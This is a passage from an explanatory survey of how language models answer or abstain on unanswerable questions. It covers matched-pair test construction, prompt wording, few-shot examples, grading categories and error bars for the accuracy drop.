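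The two models seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-4o did worse as the path got longer, and in the sample replies it lost track of which item was which. o3-mini did worst on the shortest problems. Ouyang read 20 of its false answers to these problems, and in all 20 it had assumed that a dish costs the same at every restaurant. In one problem, a pizza and three lasagnas at Taste Good Cuisine cost $48, and the other sentences give prices at Urban Plate, where a lasagna is $6 and a pizza works out at $15. o3-mini called equal prices a "common (though unstated) assumption", used $15 for the pizza at Taste Good Cuisine too, and got $11 for the lasagna, although the same assumption would make it $6.

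Adding three solvable and three unsolvable worked examples to the prompt cut o3-mini's false-answer rate to between 2.4% and 3.6%. GPT-4o still gave false answers to 51% of the eight-step problems, and Llama 70B got worse at every depth. Apparently, o3-mini could already detect missing information but needed examples showing that it shouldn't fill the gap, whereas the other models often failed to detect it.

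Ouyang then varied the structure of the problems for GPT-4o. Longer paths, side branches and composite names such as "a burger at Bistro Nice" all raised the false-answer rate. The rate also depended on the position of the cut. In eight-step problems, GPT-4o gave false answers more than 60% of the time when the cut was three to six steps from the target, and more than 70% at five. The rate was below 50% at one, two or seven steps. A cut close to the target is probably easier to find because few sentences lead back to it, and a cut at the root often leaves no prices in the text.

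OpenAI has released much newer models since, so these rates no longer describe its best systems. The generator is still useful because it can produce new problems for any model.

### Why single-deletion pairs are cleaner

A TreeCut problem and its cut version form a matched pair, meaning that they differ only in one controlled change, which makes the second unanswerable. If a test's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different writers or sources, they may also differ in length, vocabulary and difficulty, any of which can produce a drop in accuracy. A model could also learn to recognise unanswerable questions by their style, such as the frequent "n't" in those of SQuAD 2.0. With a matched pair, the controlled change is the most likely explanation for a difference in behaviour.

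Pairs also show whether a model could solve the problem in the first place. Some flaws appear only partway through the calculation, so a model that can't do the arithmetic may never reach them. Ma and colleagues therefore also compute a score using only the flawed versions of problems that the model solves in their original form. This raised GPT-4o's score only slightly, from 0.607 to 0.624 out of 1, so weak arithmetic was not its main problem there.

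Deletion is the cleanest change because it adds no words that could reveal the flaw, but it has to remove something the solver needs. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, propose a way to check this before testing any model. They use 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, "is". Deleting that example removes a word the solver needs for two of the questions.

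The Question Damage Score counts such questions. For an example *j*,

$$D_Q(j) = \text{number of questions that need a word found in example } j \text{ and in no other example}.$$

Majmudar and Filatova call a puzzle fragile if at least one of its examples scores above zero, and robust if none does. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 are fragile and 7 are robust. Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of every puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example.

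The same score can be applied to Ouyang's food prices by deleting sentences instead of examples. Suppose the test asks for the prices of the egg, the sandwich and the pie. Deleting the burger's price makes all three questions unanswerable. Deleting the sentence that links eggs to burgers makes two unanswerable, and deleting the one about pies makes one unanswerable. If a second sentence repeated the link between eggs and burgers, deleting either copy would leave all three answerable. Majmudar and Filatova say that for this to work, a task must have a self-contained text, parts that a researcher can remove one at a time, a way to compute which questions depend on which parts, and a verified answer key.

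A model that abstains on an altered puzzle may not be reacting to the deletion, since it may have abstained on the original too. The models had instructions to reply "N/A" when the examples were insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 30 of the 106 altered puzzles, but it had also abstained on the original in nine of these cases. The other 21 were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11). Random deletions sometimes remove an essential example too, but if Claude had been reacting to the loss of essential examples, the targeted deletions should have led to clearly more abstentions. GPT-5.4 abstained twice and Gemini 3 Flash six times. Only two of those eight abstentions, both Gemini's, were on puzzles the model had answered in their original form.

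On 21 of these puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well after a deletion that Gemini, acting as a judge, had classified as making the puzzle unsolvable. Fourteen of these were ties, which prove little because the score covers all the questions in a puzzle, and Gemini may have got the damaged ones wrong both times. The score rose on the other seven, including from 0.70 to 0.90 on a Cherokee puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that the models may have memorised the published puzzles or inferred the lost words. Chance could also explain some of the gains, since each model attempted each version only once.

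### When the edit fails

A deleted fact can sometimes be inferred from the rest of the text. The Question Damage Score treats each written word as a unit, so it may count a word as lost even though its stem appears in another example. Gemini judged 13 of the 46 fragile puzzles still solvable after the targeted deletion. In a word problem, everyday knowledge can fill the gap, so deleting "there are 7 days in a week" changes nothing. The best check is to write down two ways of completing the problem that fit the text and give different answers, as with the blackboard numbers. If nobody can find a second way, the problem may still be solvable. Another check is to give the edited version to people who haven't seen the original. If most of them reach the same number, they are probably relying on a convention, and the editor should state it or rule it out. A sentence saying that prices differ between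 restaurants would have blocked o3-mini's shortcut.

Other edits make a problem absurd rather than incomplete. In one of Ma and colleagues' problems, Carl pays for cookies with a $10 bill and the question asks how many kittens he has. A model can reject this without doing arithmetic, so it is a poor test of whether the model detects a missing number. In another, John and Jack have "30 square centimeters to walk to school". A model from Alibaba's Qwen family identified square centimeters as a unit of area, then assumed ordinary centimeters and calculated a distance, which seems a reasonable way to help.

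Some conditions meant to be impossible are only unusual. In one problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter. Ma and colleagues count this as unreasonable because he ends up with −$200, but people do overspend, and "he is $200 short" is a fair answer. An editor can catch such problems by showing readers only the changed sentence. If the sentence looks wrong on its own, the problem belongs in a separate category with its own score.

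Finally, the model may have memorized the original problem. UMWP, Unreasonable Math Problems and SUM all start from published problems, many with published solutions. One check is to give the model only the final question, since a correct answer must then come from memory or a lucky guess. Majmudar and Filatova tried this with their puzzles, and all three models they tested occasionally answered correctly. GSM8K-Abstain also keeps only the question, but to test whether models abstain.

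Changing a problem's numbers before deleting anything helps show where a model's answer comes from. In the Kyle problem, DeepSeek-R1's answer of $26 could have come from memory or from guessing a 25% discount. Suppose a researcher changes the problem so that Kyle pays $21 after a 30% discount, which makes the original price $30, and then deletes the discount. A model that still answers $26 is almost certainly repeating the published answer. One that answers $28 has assumed a 25% discount, either from memory or as a guess. The researcher would need a new story that the model can't have seen to distinguish memory from guessing.

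## Wording the instruction to the model

A payphone charges $0.25 a minute for the first 16 minutes of a call and $0.20 a minute after that, so a 36-minute call costs $8. If the problem omits the opening rate *r*, the cost is 16*r* + 4 dollars, and the problem has no numerical answer. A researcher can give a model the incomplete problem without comment, or can add a warning that some problems lack information and that the model should abstain on those. A model that gets the warning only has to judge whether this is one of those problems. Otherwise it has to detect the missing rate and point it out unprompted, as it would if a user had copied the problem carelessly.

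Researchers use four main kinds of instruction, often in combination:

| Instruction | Typical wording | What unanswerable accuracy then measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | The text and the question alone | Whether the model detects the gap and reports it unprompted |
| Use only the text | "Answer from the passage only" | Whether the model keeps outside knowledge out of its reply |
| Permission to abstain | "If the text does not settle the question, say so" | How well the model sorts questions once warned |
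| Examples | A passage, a question and the reply "unanswerable" | How well it sorts them after seeing how an abstention looks |

Telling a model to use only the text makes the most sense in reading comprehension, where it tells the model not to answer from memory. In a word problem, the same instruction could rule out facts the model needs, such as the number of days in a week.

An instruction can let the model abstain when it is unsure or when the question cannot be answered. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which concerns multiple-choice questions without a correct option, uses both "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" and "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". A model that assumes a 25% discount in the Kyle problem without saying so may have high confidence in its answer of $26, in which case the first wording does not tell it to abstain.

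### With and without a warning

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how much a warning helps. They used GPT-4.1 to insert errors into 1,200 mathematics problems and gave the problems to 15 models, with and without the instruction "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering". GPT-4o reported the error in 11% of problems without the instruction and 57% with it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 4% and 74%. The instruction moved o4-mini from last place to second, while DeepSeek-V3, which had led with 41%, fell to eighth.

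These figures measure how often models report planted contradictions and faulty solution steps, not how much accuracy they lose on questions with missing information. A model gets credit for reporting an error even if it then answers anyway. In one problem, a school has both twice and three times as many boys as girls. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the conflict, picked the second ratio and answered 48 teachers, which counted as a success. Li and colleagues didn't try the instruction on sound problems, so the improvement may come with false alarms.

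Li and Gu (2026) did include answerable questions in *AbstentionOPSD*. They tested three small Qwen3 reasoning models on 744 questions, 404 of them unanswerable. The set includes matched pairs of mathematics problems as well as questions on history and graduate-level science. Their two-sentence instruction tells the model to answer if the question is answerable from the given information and to abstain if it is not.

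| Qwen3 model | Answerable / unanswerable accuracy, no instruction | Drop | Answerable / unanswerable accuracy, with instruction | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 84.7% / 53.5% | 31.2 | 82.6% / 69.6% | 13.0 |
| 4B | 90.6% / 47.0% | 43.6 | 90.3% / 74.8% | 15.5 |
| 8B | 92.1% / 47.8% | 44.3 | 90.0% / 78.7% | 11.3 |

The instruction removed more than half of each drop, and false abstentions stayed below 1%. The instruction also shortened the replies to unanswerable questions from about 4,500 tokens to between 1,600 and 2,100. A reply counted as a success only if the model finished its reasoning, so part of the gain may come from fewer unfinished replies.

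### Questions that the text covers only in part

Real questions often have several parts, and a document may answer only some of them. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote five three-part questions about immigration, education and software. One asks whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered. Each question comes with six versions of the reference material. Three versions cover one part, two cover two parts, and one covers all three. The resulting 30 cases contain 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts.

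The partial versions are meant to invite conclusions that the material doesn't support. One states that applicants pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the visa holder, but omits what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free for all of them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times, which gave 150 responses and 450 parts for each model under each prompt. The basic prompt only introduced the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the material. Excluding refusals, Haiku made unsupported claims on 140 of the 196 parts that the material did not cover (71%), and Llama did so on 161 of 178 (90%). Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

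The downside was that Llama withheld answers on 7% of the covered parts, up from 1%, while Haiku withheld none. If a covered part counts as correct only when the answer adds nothing unsupported, Haiku's drop went from about 46 points to about −2.

Mohammadi counted any claim the material did not back up as unsupported, including correct facts about British visas. The basic prompt did not limit the models to that material, and a human adviser in that position would probably use what they knew. The 71% is therefore a better measure of how freely Haiku adds outside information than of how often it misleads people.

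The study is small, and one person wrote all the cases. Haiku's rate under the basic prompt ranged from 40% on the family rights question to 97% on the question about automating job applications, so different questions could easily have moved the average. Haiku also judged the responses, including its own. The choice of judge doesn't explain the instruction's large effect, though, because when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the rates were 85% and 93% without the instruction and 2% and 9% with it.

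Sonnet graded the covered parts more strictly. Even with the instruction, it flagged unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's answers to those parts and 19% of Llama's. Many of these additions overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no".

The addition is two sentences, although Mohammadi describes it as one. The first restricts the model to the text, and the second tells it what to do when the text doesn't contain the answer. The experiment can't show which mattered more.

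Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, comes closer to separating them. Three small models answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, each with five retrieved passages. Every prompt told the model to use only the passages, and one version added a rule to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models gave false answers 0% to 27% of the time without the rule and 0% to 1% with it. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the rate was below 4% even without the rule.

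This suggests that most of the effect comes from restricting the model to the text. However, Setiawan required every reply to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", so even the models without the rule had been told they could abstain.

Telling a model to use only the text can also backfire if the text is wrong. Setiawan edited some passages to support a wrong answer, in one case by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer, and counted any answer as a failure. With the abstention rule, models still answered 41.6% of these questions. But a model told to use only the passages is following its instructions when it names Anne Archer, so the 41.6% is not comparable to rates of false answers on questions whose text does not determine the answer.

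### The cost on answerable questions

An instruction that makes a model abstain more often usually makes it abstain on some questions it could have answered. When the passages contained the answer, the abstention rule in Setiawan's experiment lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. The models withdrew 378 answers, of which 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% correct. Since about 43% of all their answers had been wrong by exact match before the rule, the withdrawn answers were only somewhat less accurate than average.

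Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found a larger loss of accuracy in another format. They gave three models 1,000 logic questions, each with a definite answer, that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had nearly the same effect. In one reply, the model chose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

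Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked again the questions the models had abstained on. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so with the option available, the models had abstained on some questions they could solve. But they had scored about 79% on the full set, so they had tended to abstain on the harder questions. The 66% is roughly what one would expect if they could solve a third of these questions and guessed the rest.

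### Showing the model examples

Examples might teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions, or they might just make it abstain more. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the patient's referral without seeing the report, and 154 of the questions had no answer in it. These questions are therefore closer to what a doctor might ask than SQuAD 2.0's deliberately misleading ones.

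Every prompt included an instruction to copy the shortest passage that answers the question or mark the question unanswerable. Sinha and McDonald then added examples one at a time. The answer to the first was in the radiology report's Findings section, which describes what the images show. The answer to the second was in the Impression section, which gives the radiologist's conclusions. The third was an unanswerable question about gallbladder stones in a patient who had a stone in the bile duct and no longer had a gallbladder.

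| Examples in the prompt | False answers, average | False abstentions, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| One answerable | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Two answerable | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Adding the unanswerable example produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions, and 12 of the 13 models abstained on these questions more often than before. The withdrawn answers had an average F1 of 0.70, against 0.75 for the answers the models kept, and about three quarters of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5. If the example had taught the models to recognise weak answers, the withdrawn ones should have been clearly worse. The difference could be due to chance, though Sinha and McDonald cannot rule out a modest tendency to drop weaker answers.

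On the unanswerable questions, the example removed 73 false answers and added 18, a net reduction of 55. Llama 4 Scout accounts for 34 of the 55, and the rate of false answers fell in only 7 of the 13 models. Overall, the models lost about three good answers for each false answer they avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the model is used, because a false answer gives a doctor an unsupported claim, while a false abstention sends the doctor back to the report.

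Scout's results also show that giving only answerable examples can increase false answers. Its rate of false answers was 26% with no examples, 40% after one answerable example, 34% after a second, and 12% after an unanswerable one was added. The unanswerable example lowered the rate by 22 percentage points, but 8 of those points only reversed the increase that the answerable examples had caused.

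All 13 models saw the same three examples in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of including an unanswerable example from the effect of adding a third example. It also can't show whether a more obviously unanswerable example would have worked better. The effect also varies by model. On Ouyang's food-price problems, answerable and unanswerable examples helped o3-mini far more than GPT-4o.

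### An early comparison of prompts

In 2024, Saadat and colleagues compared five prompts on word problems, using four GPT-4-family models and 1,000 matched pairs from UMWP. They made each problem a multiple-choice question with "I Don't Know/None of the above" as the fifth option. The basic prompt already told the models to choose that option if a problem lacked information or was unclear. The other four prompts added two examples, a role as a mathematics expert, a stronger warning about wrong answers, or a request to reason step by step.

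No addition to the instruction helped every model. The stronger warning changed overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and lowered it by about 8 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 5 for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.6% to 85.6% but lowered GPT-4o's from 97.7% to 87.9%.

Saadat and colleagues conclude that advanced prompts do little to improve abstention. Every prompt they tested gave the model permission to abstain, so their design better supports the narrower conclusion that repeating this permission adds little. Without a condition that left it out, the experiment doesn't show how much the permission itself affects abstention.

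The overall accuracies combine both halves of the test, so they only put an upper limit on the drop. GPT-4o scored 97.7% overall, so it scored at least 95.4% on each half and dropped by at most 4.6 points. GPT-4 scored 75.6%, so it could have dropped by almost 49 points. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models are old and choosing a fifth option is easier than writing, unprompted, that a question can't be answered.

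### How far the instruction explains the drop

When one short instruction removes nearly all of a model's false answers, the model was evidently able to abstain, so its drop in accuracy under the basic prompt must partly reflect how it interpreted the task. This seems to explain Mohammadi's results well, because an adviser may reasonably fill gaps from general knowledge. It explains word problems less well, because general knowledge can't supply the payphone's opening rate. The model might still treat the problem as a school exercise that must have an answer, but then it should state the rate it assumed.

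Besides changing how a model interprets the task, a warning to check the premises may make it look for flaws it would otherwise have missed. The rise in o4-mini's score from 4% to 74% therefore doesn't show that it had noticed those errors without the warning.

Other drops persist even when the prompt explicitly allows the model to abstain. The Qwen3 models still lost 11 to 16 points with Li and Gu's instruction, and GPT-4o lost 48 points on Ouyang's longest problems with a prompt that asked for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues' system prompt for AbstentionBench also raised abstention but didn't solve the problem. In these cases, the models still gave false answers after being told what to do, so misunderstanding the task can't be the whole explanation.

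A model's score with an instruction also doesn't show the best it can do. Li and Gu trained the 4B Qwen3 model for ten steps on the incomplete payphone problem alone, using its own behaviour under the instruction as the target. It then abstained on 86.1% of the unanswerable questions without any instruction, compared with 74.8% with the instruction but no training. False abstentions rose from 0.6% to 3.2%.

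### Which prompts to report

A report on the accuracy drop should give results for the same questions under at least two prompts. One should not mention unanswerable questions, and the other should warn the model that the text may not settle the question and tell it to say so in that case. Results from the first prompt are closer to what ordinary users will see, and comparing the two shows how much of the drop the warning removes. Reading comprehension tests would also benefit from a third prompt that restricts the model to the passage without mentioning abstention, because the effect of that restriction is otherwise hard to separate from the effect of allowing the model to abstain.

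If the researchers also include examples in the prompt, they should compare a set that includes unanswerable questions with an equally long set that does not, and also report the result without examples. They should test answerable questions in every condition, because a prompt may reduce false answers by making the model abstain on everything difficult.

The report should print each prompt in full, including the required output format. An "abstain" field or a fifth option signals that declining is allowed, so a test that includes one doesn't measure whether the model detects unanswerable questions unprompted, even if the instruction doesn't mention them.

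## Grading the replies and calculating the drop

Once a model has replied to every question, someone has to sort the replies. Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind and a model gets these results:

| | Correct answer | Wrong or false answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answerable questions | C = 80 | W = 15 | F = 5 |
| 100 unanswerable questions | not possible | X = 50 | T = 50 |

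The five counts are enough to calculate all the usual measures:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable accuracy | C / (C + W + F) | 80% |
| Unanswerable accuracy, or abstention recall | T / (T + X) | 50% |
| Drop | answerable accuracy − unanswerable accuracy | 30 points |
| Willingness to answer | (C + W) / (C + W + F) | 95% |
| Drop by willingness | willingness to answer − unanswerable accuracy | 45 points |
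| False abstention rate | F / (C + W + F) | 5% |
| Abstention precision | T / (T + F) | 91% |
| Youden's J | unanswerable accuracy − false abstention rate | 45 points |

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, here 50 out of 55. It depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. With 900 answerable questions and the same behaviour, the model would falsely abstain 45 times, and precision would fall to 53%.

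Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, measures how much more often the model abstains on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. It is 100 points for a model that abstains on every unanswerable question and no answerable ones, and zero for a model that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random. J equals the drop by willingness here only because the model abstained on exactly half of the unanswerable questions. If it had abstained on 70 of them, J would be 65 points and the drop by willingness would be 25.

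Papers use the same names for different quantities. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), the "abstention rate" covers only questions that call for abstention, which gives 50% in the example. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, divide by all questions, which would give 27.5%. Their "precision" is the share of definite answers that are correct, which gives 80 out of 145, or 55%. Sekharan and colleagues leave wrong answers to answerable questions out of the denominator, which would give 62%.

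### Correctness or willingness

The drop is 30 points when replies are graded by correctness and 45 when they are graded by willingness to answer. The difference comes from the 15 wrong answers to answerable questions, where the model was right to attempt an answer but misread the text or made an arithmetic error.

Correctness is the better measure for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. Most published accuracies come from answerable questions, and the drop by correctness shows how much worse the model does when the text lacks the answer. Willingness is more useful for studying why models fail, because it measures only whether the model answers or abstains. It also allows a fairer comparison between models that differ in arithmetic ability. But it gives full credit for wrong answers, so a model that replied "7" to every problem would have a perfect willingness score.

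### What can hide the drop

The model in the example has a combined score of 65%, which depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If *p* is the share of unanswerable questions, then

$$\text{combined score} = \text{answerable accuracy} - p \times \text{drop}.$$

With 10% unanswerable questions, the same model would score 77%. When researchers add unanswerable questions to a test and nothing else changes, the combined score falls by only *p* times the drop. If half the questions are unanswerable, a 30-point drop lowers the score by 15 points. The best early reader's fall of 19.5 points between SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 is therefore consistent with a drop of up to 40 points.

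Combined scores can also rank models misleadingly. In Sekharan and colleagues' test on SQuAD 2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%. Gemini matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions but gave 138 more false answers, so Claude did better for a user who mainly wants to avoid false answers.

A combined score needs a baseline for comparison, such as the 48.9 that a program gets on the SQuAD 2.0 test set by always abstaining. The three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored between 62.1 and 66.3 F1, which is 13.2 to 17.4 points above that baseline. On the training set, where only a third of the questions are unanswerable, the same program would score 33.

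Tuning the abstention threshold on a half-and-half test, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did, can hide the drop too. Suppose a lower threshold makes the example model abstain more often, and it now gets 70 answerable questions right and abstains on 75 unanswerable ones. Its combined score on the half-and-half test rises from 65% to 72.5%, and its drop goes from 30 points to −5. But if only 10% of users' questions are unanswerable, the new threshold lowers the combined score from 77% to 70.5%. The original threshold is better whenever fewer than about 29% of questions are unanswerable. A small drop on a balanced test may therefore result only from tuning the threshold for that balance.

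The drop can also look small because the answerable questions are very hard. If the example model got only 50 of them right and 45 wrong, there would be no drop, but the model would still give just as many false answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues found something close to this when they tested models on multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. They made half of the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option, and gave every question an "I Don't Know/None of the above" option. The willingness figures below are calculated from their published rates.

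| Model | Answerable accuracy | Unanswerable accuracy | Drop | Drop by willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.6% | 0.6% | 28 | 99 |
| GPT-4 32K | 49.3% | 22.8% | 27 | 74 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never abstained. Its correctness fell by only 28 points, about as much as the other model's, because it had so little knowledge of Carnatic music.

### Turning text into counts

The simplest way to grade free text is to search for a fixed phrase. Liu and colleagues told models to put "I don't know" in a box if a problem was unsolvable, and then to give a reason in a set format. They counted a finished reply as an abstention if it contained either the phrase or such a reason. This method is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but the instruction signals that some problems may be unsolvable. The rule would also count a reply as an abstention if it had a number in the box and a reason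 why the problem is unsolvable, while a reply that only asked for the missing discount would fit none of their categories.

A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues had another model compare each stated reason with a reference explanation. Qwen3-8B abstained on 80.0% of the unanswerable UMWP problems and gave the right reason on 72.3%. It answered 94.3% of the answerable ones correctly, so its drop is 14 points if any abstention counts and 22 if the reason has to be right.

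Exact match works well for models that copy a span from the passage, but it can reject correct answers from models that write their own sentences. One SQuAD 2.0 question has the reference answer "round trip through all sites in Milan". Sekharan and colleagues point out that a reply describing a trip of at most 10 km to every site in Milan would score zero. Abstaining only requires an empty answer, so strict matching lowers measured accuracy on answerable questions but not on unanswerable ones, which makes the drop look smaller than it is.

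The grading method can change the sign of the drop. Claude Opus 4.6 abstained on 91.5% of the unanswerable questions and matched a reference on 78.9% of the answerable ones, a drop of −13 points. Most of its failures on answerable questions were non-matching answers rather than abstentions, and a judge model accepted nearly all of those answers as supported by the passage. Measured by willingness to answer, the drop is +5 points. The true drop by correctness lies between −13, if every non-matching answer was wrong, and +5, if every one was right.

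Many researchers now use a language model to judge whether a reply is an abstention. A judge can handle varied wording, but its mistakes affect scores on both answerable and unanswerable questions. If it recognises 90% of real abstentions and mistakes 5% of definite answers for abstentions, the measured unanswerable accuracy in the example would be 47.5% instead of 50%, and the false abstention rate would be 9.25% instead of 5%. Youden's J would fall from 45 points to about 38. The judge's prompt should not include whether the question is answerable, since that could bias the judgement, although AbstentionBench does include this label.

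Researchers usually check a judge against people. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, GPT-5 sorted replies into five categories, and three human experts agreed with it on about 98% of sampled replies from GPT-5 itself and 95% of those from a large Qwen model. This agreement is good evidence that the judge applied the categories as intended, but it doesn't show whether each category deserves the credit it receives.

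### Replies that could count either way

Suppose all 100 unanswerable questions in the example resemble the Kyle problem without its discount, and the replies fall into six groups. The last column shows what happens to the 30-point drop if the grader reverses the verdict on one group alone.

| Reply | Number | Verdict so far | Drop if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price depends on the discount, which is missing | 30 | Abstention | 60 |
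| Conditional answer: the price is 19.50 / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount | 8 | Abstention | 38 |
| Question back to the user: what was the discount? | 12 | Abstention | 42 |
| Stated assumption: with a 25% discount, the price was $26 | 10 | False answer | 20 |
| $26, with doubts voiced only in the working | 15 | False answer | 15 |
| $26, with no doubts anywhere | 25 | False answer | 5 |

Graders should agree on the first and last groups, but they can reasonably disagree about the other four. A grader who accepts only plain abstentions would report a drop of 50 points, while one who accepts everything except the last group would report a drop of 5 points for the same replies.

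Clarifying questions and conditional answers seem the easiest replies to grade, since neither invents a fact. Kirichenko and colleagues instruct their judge to count a request for clarification as an abstention. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* gives 100 for a question, 75 for a conditional answer, 50 for a plain abstention, 25 for a stated assumption and 0 for a silent false answer. A phrase search may still misgrade questions and conditional answers. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a boxed formula without a stated reason counts as a false answer.

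Graded scoring can reverse the ranking that binary scoring gives. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* compares a Qwen3-8B model trained to say "I don't know" with one trained to ask or give conditional answers where possible. On UMWP, the model trained to say "I don't know" abstained more often under a binary grader that checked for that reply (95.2% against 91.3%), but the other model had the higher graded score (51.5 against 45.7). The prompts also differed, since only the binary test's prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know". Subtracting a graded score from answerable accuracy does not give a valid drop, because a model that abstained on every unanswerable question would score only 50.

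**Replies that state an assumption** are harder to grade. A user who reads "with a 25% discount" can correct the figure, so the reply is much safer than a bare $26. But it is still a definite answer that the text doesn't support, and a program that extracts only the final number would lose the warning. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* gives such a reply little credit, whereas the AbstentionBench judge could pass it if the caveat is clear enough. It is probably best to report these replies as a separate group.

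Most graders should judge only the final reply, because that is often all users see. Kirichenko and colleagues do this by default, and Li and Gu did the same. When Kirichenko and colleagues also showed the judge the model's working, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but abstention precision fell. Precision fell most for models such as s1, which was trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps.

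Precision falls because models also voice doubts about answerable questions. If the example model had done so before 10 of its 80 correct answers, counting doubts as abstentions would lower answerable accuracy to 70% and raise unanswerable accuracy to 65%, making the drop 5 points instead of 15. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by looking for unusually frequent doubts. Its program counts 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", and stops the model when they appear more often than is normal for answerable problems. The program can then return an abstention, but the result measures the combined performance of the model and the program.

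A reply that reaches the length limit without a final answer gives the user nothing, so it is reasonable to count it as a failure in both the answerable and unanswerable halves, though not as a false answer. Liu and colleagues tested a small Llama model, further trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on SUM's contest problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable problems, gave false answers to 27.8% and failed to finish the other 55.3%. Its accuracy on the answerable problems was 62.0%, so its drop was 45 points. That figure alone doesn't show that most of the failures on unanswerable problems were unfinished replies rather than false answers. Leaving unfinished replies out of the unanswerable half alone would reduce the drop to 24 points, but the limit may also have prevented some correct answers in the answerable half. It is better to report the unfinished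 share for each half and try a longer limit.

### Sampling error

A different set of questions would have given a somewhat different drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set, which makes it possible to estimate this variation. Let *A* be answerable accuracy, *U* unanswerable accuracy, and *n* the number of questions in each half. If the questions in the two halves are unrelated, the standard error of the drop is

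$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + \frac{U(1-U)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. With 300 questions per half, *A* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.5:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{300} + \frac{0.25}{300}} = 0.037$$

The drop is therefore 30 ± 7.2 points, or about 23 to 37. With 100 questions per half, the interval would be about 17 to 43. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. These intervals don't account for disagreement about grading, which changed the drop by up to 45 points in the example.

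Small differences between models are often within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues used 300 UMWP problems in each half and found a drop of 14.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.0 for Qwen3-14B, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Matched pairs usually allow a sharper test. Some problems are long or confusing in both versions, and comparing each problem with its own altered version removes much of that variation. Suppose the 300 questions in each half form 300 pairs:

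| | Abstains on the unanswerable version | Does not abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the answerable version correctly | 140 | 100 |
| Does not answer it correctly | 10 | 50 |

The accuracies are still 80% and 50%. The drop is now the average difference within pairs, (100 − 10) / 300 = 30 points. Miller's formula for two models that answer the same questions also works for one model that answers two versions of each question. If *b* pairs favour the answerable version and *c* favour the unanswerable one,

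$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \text{drop}^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.367 - 0.09}{300}} = 0.030$$

This gives an interval of 30 ± 6.0 points. Without pairing, the same precision would require about 445 questions per half.

Pairing narrows the interval only if the model tends to do well on both versions of a problem or badly on both. That may not hold if it has memorized some of the originals, because it would then tend to solve the answerable version and repeat the memorized answer to the unanswerable one. Pairing would then give a wider interval, and the unpaired formula would understate the uncertainty.

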